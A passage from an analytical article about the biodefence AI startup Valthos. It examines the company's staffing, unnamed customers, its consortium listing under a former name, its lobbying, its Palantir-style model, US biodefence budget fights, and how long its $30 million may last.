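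The launch coverage named only the two founders. For the other staff there is just a list of former employers. Valthos's June 2025 job advertisement had mentioned Palantir, DeepMind and the Broad Institute, and Built In NYC added the Arc Institute, a non-profit biology research centre in California. (It wrote "Stanford's Arc Institute", but Arc is independent and works with Stanford and two other universities.)

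That mix of backgrounds suits the product. Palantir's engineers are used to combining data from incompatible systems. DeepMind and Arc have both built well-known AI models of biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and Arc's Evo learned from the DNA of many species. It isn't public whether anyone at Valthos worked on those models. If the nine included both founders, only seven people were left to represent four institutions, so "engineers from DeepMind" may mean one or two. There is no sign that any of the four institutions is working with Valthos.

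Judging by its job advertisements, Valthos seems to have spent its first year building the science and then turned to selling it. In August 2025 it advertised for a computational biologist and an applied AI engineer, and the day after the launch it advertised for a software engineer. In April 2026 it sought a product engineer and a "forward deployed" engineer to work alongside customers, and in May it sought someone to run sales. However, Startups.gallery still listed the two August jobs that spring. Startup.jobs has listed nine open positions, as many as the whole staff at launch, but this is probably too high because job sites often leave old advertisements up.

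### Customers without names

Bloomberg reported at launch that the US government would be a primary customer, but named no customer, contract or manufacturing partner.

Valthos said in *Operations* (2026), its May advertisement for the sales job, that it had government and drug-company customers. The duties listed there suggest a business at an early stage. The new employee would be responsible for the process that "turns a first conversation into a funded contract", including managing bids for research grants reserved for small businesses, responses to agencies' open calls for research, and "other transaction" agreements, a flexible kind of government contract that avoids many of the usual purchasing rules.

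A startup's "customer" might be an agency with a signed contract worth millions or a laboratory trying the software for free. A week before the sales advertisement, Valthos had advertised for the product engineer to build prototypes for "pilots, demos, and customer discovery". Customer discovery means interviewing possible buyers to find out what they would pay for. The company also warned applicants that customer needs were "still evolving". These details are normal for a company 18 months old, and they fit small trials better than large contracts.

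HoX, a Seattle company in the same field that combines laboratory robots with a data system, announced a $2 million pilot with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to build a system for detecting biological threats as they emerge. In its press release, HoX also named the military programme funding the pilot and quoted the Pentagon official responsible. No comparable announcement has come out about Valthos.

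When OpenAI launched its Rosalind Biodefense programme, it named several organisations that were using or about to use the model, but Valthos was also not among them. Those named included Lawrence Livermore, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the vaccine coalition CEPI and Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders. OpenAI called them a first set, so Valthos may have joined later. It may instead prefer its own models.

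Outsiders have only Valthos's word that its customers exist. It may have contracts it hasn't made public, because some government customers ask suppliers not to publicise their work, and a company that handles sensitive biological data has its own reasons to be discreet.

### A consortium listing under another name

The clearest sign of a connection between Valthos and the US government is its page in the members' directory of the Medical Technology Enterprise Consortium (MTEC), a non-profit that connects companies, universities and hospitals with the US Army's medical research command. The Army describes a medical problem, members propose prototypes, and the Army pays for the ones it selects, usually through "other transaction" agreements. Membership allows a company to compete for this money but doesn't include a contract.

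The MTEC directory lists Valthos under two names. One entry is headed "Project Biosecurity, Inc." but describes Valthos. Another copy of the entry has Valthos in the heading and "project biosecurity inc" in its web address. Websites usually generate an address from a page's first title and keep it when the title changes, so Project Biosecurity was probably an earlier name for the company, perhaps one it used in stealth. Companies have to give any previous names on a Form D, so the April 2026 filing could show whether this is right.

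A third version of the entry, from MTEC, gives the company's size as 1 to 50 people, which is too wide a range to establish the headcount. Like the June 2025 job advertisement, it lists San Francisco as well as New York, so Valthos may have some staff in San Francisco.

A web search for Valthos or Project Biosecurity turns up no federal contract or grant. USAspending, the government's public database of awards, would be a more reliable place to check, but it leaves out classified work, and the military has often recorded consortium awards under the name of the firm that manages the consortium. If Valthos won money through MTEC, the award might not appear under either name.

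### Two lobbying firms

Valthos paid the Washington lobbying firm Invariant $40,000 for the second quarter of 2026, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. Three Invariant lobbyists, all of whom had worked for members or committees of Congress, pressed for wording on AI and biological threat detection in the annual defence policy bill. An earlier Invariant filing, which congress.wiki summarises, lists much the same subject but no spending.

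Invariant's work ended on 15 June, while Congress was still writing the bill. Valthos already had a second firm, Lewis-Burke Associates, which had registered it as a client with effect from 21 April, so the two overlapped for about eight weeks. The sales advertisement of 1 May also mentions "external lobbyists" in the plural. Legis1 found no sign of another firm and wondered whether Valthos had changed its strategy or got what it wanted.

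Lewis-Burke is best known for helping universities and research institutes win federal science funding, and its registration lists Valthos's business as "Biodefense R&D". Perhaps Valthos decided that it needed research money sooner than it needed wording in the defence bill. That would fit the advertised job, which includes helping to "shape and source funding for new biodefense programs". So Valthos hoped to persuade Congress and the agencies to create new programmes, as well as bidding for existing ones.

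Lobbying of this kind is legal and common, and $40,000 is a small amount by Washington standards. The lobbying is good evidence that Valthos wants government money, but not that it has received any.

### Palantir's example

Bloomberg reported that Valthos would apply many of the principles McMahon had learned at Palantir about working with government officials as well as companies. "We need to meet operators where they are," McMahon said. Valthos's forward deployed engineers would follow Palantir's practice of adapting the software to each customer's work on site, which makes it hard to replace.

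But the method is slow and expensive, and a company with nine employees has few engineers to send. Palantir, founded in 2003, didn't report a full-year profit until 2023.

Daniel Regan, a biosecurity specialist at the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, said in the launch article that companies relying on private money find it hard to get out of the investment "valley of death". This is the gap between the early funding that pays for a prototype and the steady sales that support a business. Government purchasing widens the gap because an agency that likes a pilot may still need a year or two to find money for a full contract. Regan also questioned whether $30 million was the right amount.

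Abhishaike Mahajan objects more specifically, in the essay *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, that a biodefence company copying Palantir's way of working with officials can't count on those officials having similar budgets. Palantir built its government business as US homeland security funding rose from $16 billion to $69 billion after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Biodefence funding has had no such rise.

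Palantir's early customers could also use its software every day, because intelligence analysts are always searching for people. A biodefence agency could pay for Valthos's software for years without seeing an attack, so the software would need to be useful for ordinary outbreaks too.

Valthos's investors think the timing is right. Delian Asparouhov, a partner at Founders Fund, told Bloomberg that backing the company wouldn't have made sense a few years earlier, before technical advances made both AI-assisted bioweapons and defences against them more feasible. Brandon Reeves of Lux Capital said the threat should rank with nuclear and cyber attacks, and expected many more companies to follow. Both firms own part of Valthos, so they have a financial interest in making this case. Their argument is about the danger and doesn't address Mahajan's point about who pays, since the danger could grow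 for years before any agency gets a larger budget.

### Cuts that Congress rejected

The Trump administration proposed cutting BARDA's budget by $361 million, or about 36%, for the 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025. It also wanted to take $100 million from Project BioShield, which buys finished countermeasures. Congress refused, and gave both slightly more than they had received in 2025. It treated the health department as a whole similarly, giving it 38% more than the administration had asked for, according to Federal Budget IQ's *Final and Steady FY26 Health and Human Services Funding Outlook*.

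The administration then tried again to make cuts. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights* is the source for the 2025 and 2026 budgets and the new request below. ASPR is the health department agency that contains BARDA. The 2026 request is the 2025 budget minus the proposed cuts.

| | 2025 budget | 2026 request | 2026 budget | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | $1,015 million | $654 million | $1,050 million | $654 million |
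| Project BioShield | $825 million | $725 million | $850 million | $725 million |

For 2027, the administration seems to have proposed the same two numbers that Congress had just rejected. *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026), from the blood bank association AABB, puts the proposed cut to all of ASPR at $356 million. That is less than the $396 million BARDA alone would lose, so either other parts of ASPR would gain funding or the two cuts are measured from different baselines.

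Congress again looked reluctant. The House Appropriations Committee's June summary, *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), lists biodefence as a priority alongside biomedical research and rural health. The full committee approved the bill 34 to 28, according to Rock-Torcivia's *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research* (2026), but the Senate still had to write its own version and the two chambers would then have to agree.

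Even if Congress keeps restoring the money, a small supplier can't plan with much confidence when its main customer faces a cut of more than a third every year. The administration can also cancel projects without waiting for a budget, as it did when Robert F. Kennedy Jr, the health secretary, withdrew $500 million from BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines.

The military may be a better prospect for Valthos, although military biodefence programmes also faced proposed cuts in 2026. The administration asked for $708 million for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, $150 million less than the year before, and proposed cutting the main chemical and biological defence programme by $46 million. Mahajan couldn't find out how much the agency or the programme finally received.

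Since then the military has opened new routes for companies. In June 2026 the Army invited non-profits to run an accelerator, a programme of money and support for startups, to help move biological defence technology out of the laboratory. The programme is meant to address Regan's valley of death. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army launches $95 million biotech accelerator* (2026) reports awards of up to $95 million and a possible follow-on contract worth up to $500 million. Under the National Institutes of Health's *Interagency Agreement* with the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), the NIH can pay for countermeasure research while the military awards the contracts. The agreement runs until September 2036 and covers technology for detection and threat assessment as well as medicines, but it doesn't itself commit any money.

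### Waiting for an attack

Mahajan suggests that a real biological attack could solve the budget problem by releasing government money as suddenly as the attacks of 2001 did. Companies that already had a working product and contacts in government would get most of it, so Valthos would only have to survive until then. Mahajan thinks this explains why investors were willing to fund such companies, since venture capital depends on unlikely bets that pay enormously if they succeed.

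The history of biodefence partly supports this. Anthrax spores posted to journalists and senators in autumn 2001 killed five people. US biodefence funding rose from about $700 million that year to about $4 billion in 2002, and reached nearly $8 billion in 2005.

But Mahajan points out that much of the money went to protection against anthrax, the weapon the government had just seen, and that the government went on buying it for years. Emergent BioSolutions, the only maker of an approved anthrax vaccine for most of that time, won contracts worth billions of dollars. In 2021 a congressional investigation found that nearly half the budget of the national emergency stockpile had been spent on this vaccine over the previous decade. Emergent is still a regular supplier, and in March 2026 it won another federal contract, worth about $54 million, for a smallpox-related treatment, as Baker (2026)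 reported in *Emergent BioSolutions Gets $60m in Smallpox Contracts*.

This is awkward for Valthos, which sells a general ability to recognise and respond to new threats. After an attack, a frightened government might well prefer to buy millions of doses of a medicine against the pathogen responsible. Valthos could still earn some money by helping a manufacturer update the medicine, but the manufacturer would probably get the larger contract.

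How long Valthos can operate on its $30 million depends on how fast it hires. If it grew to 30 people at $300,000 each, it would spend $9 million a year on staff, and the money would last a little over three years, not counting computing and laboratory bills. Selling to drug companies would give it more time. They also want predictions of how a virus or a tumour will change, and their budgets don't depend on Congress.
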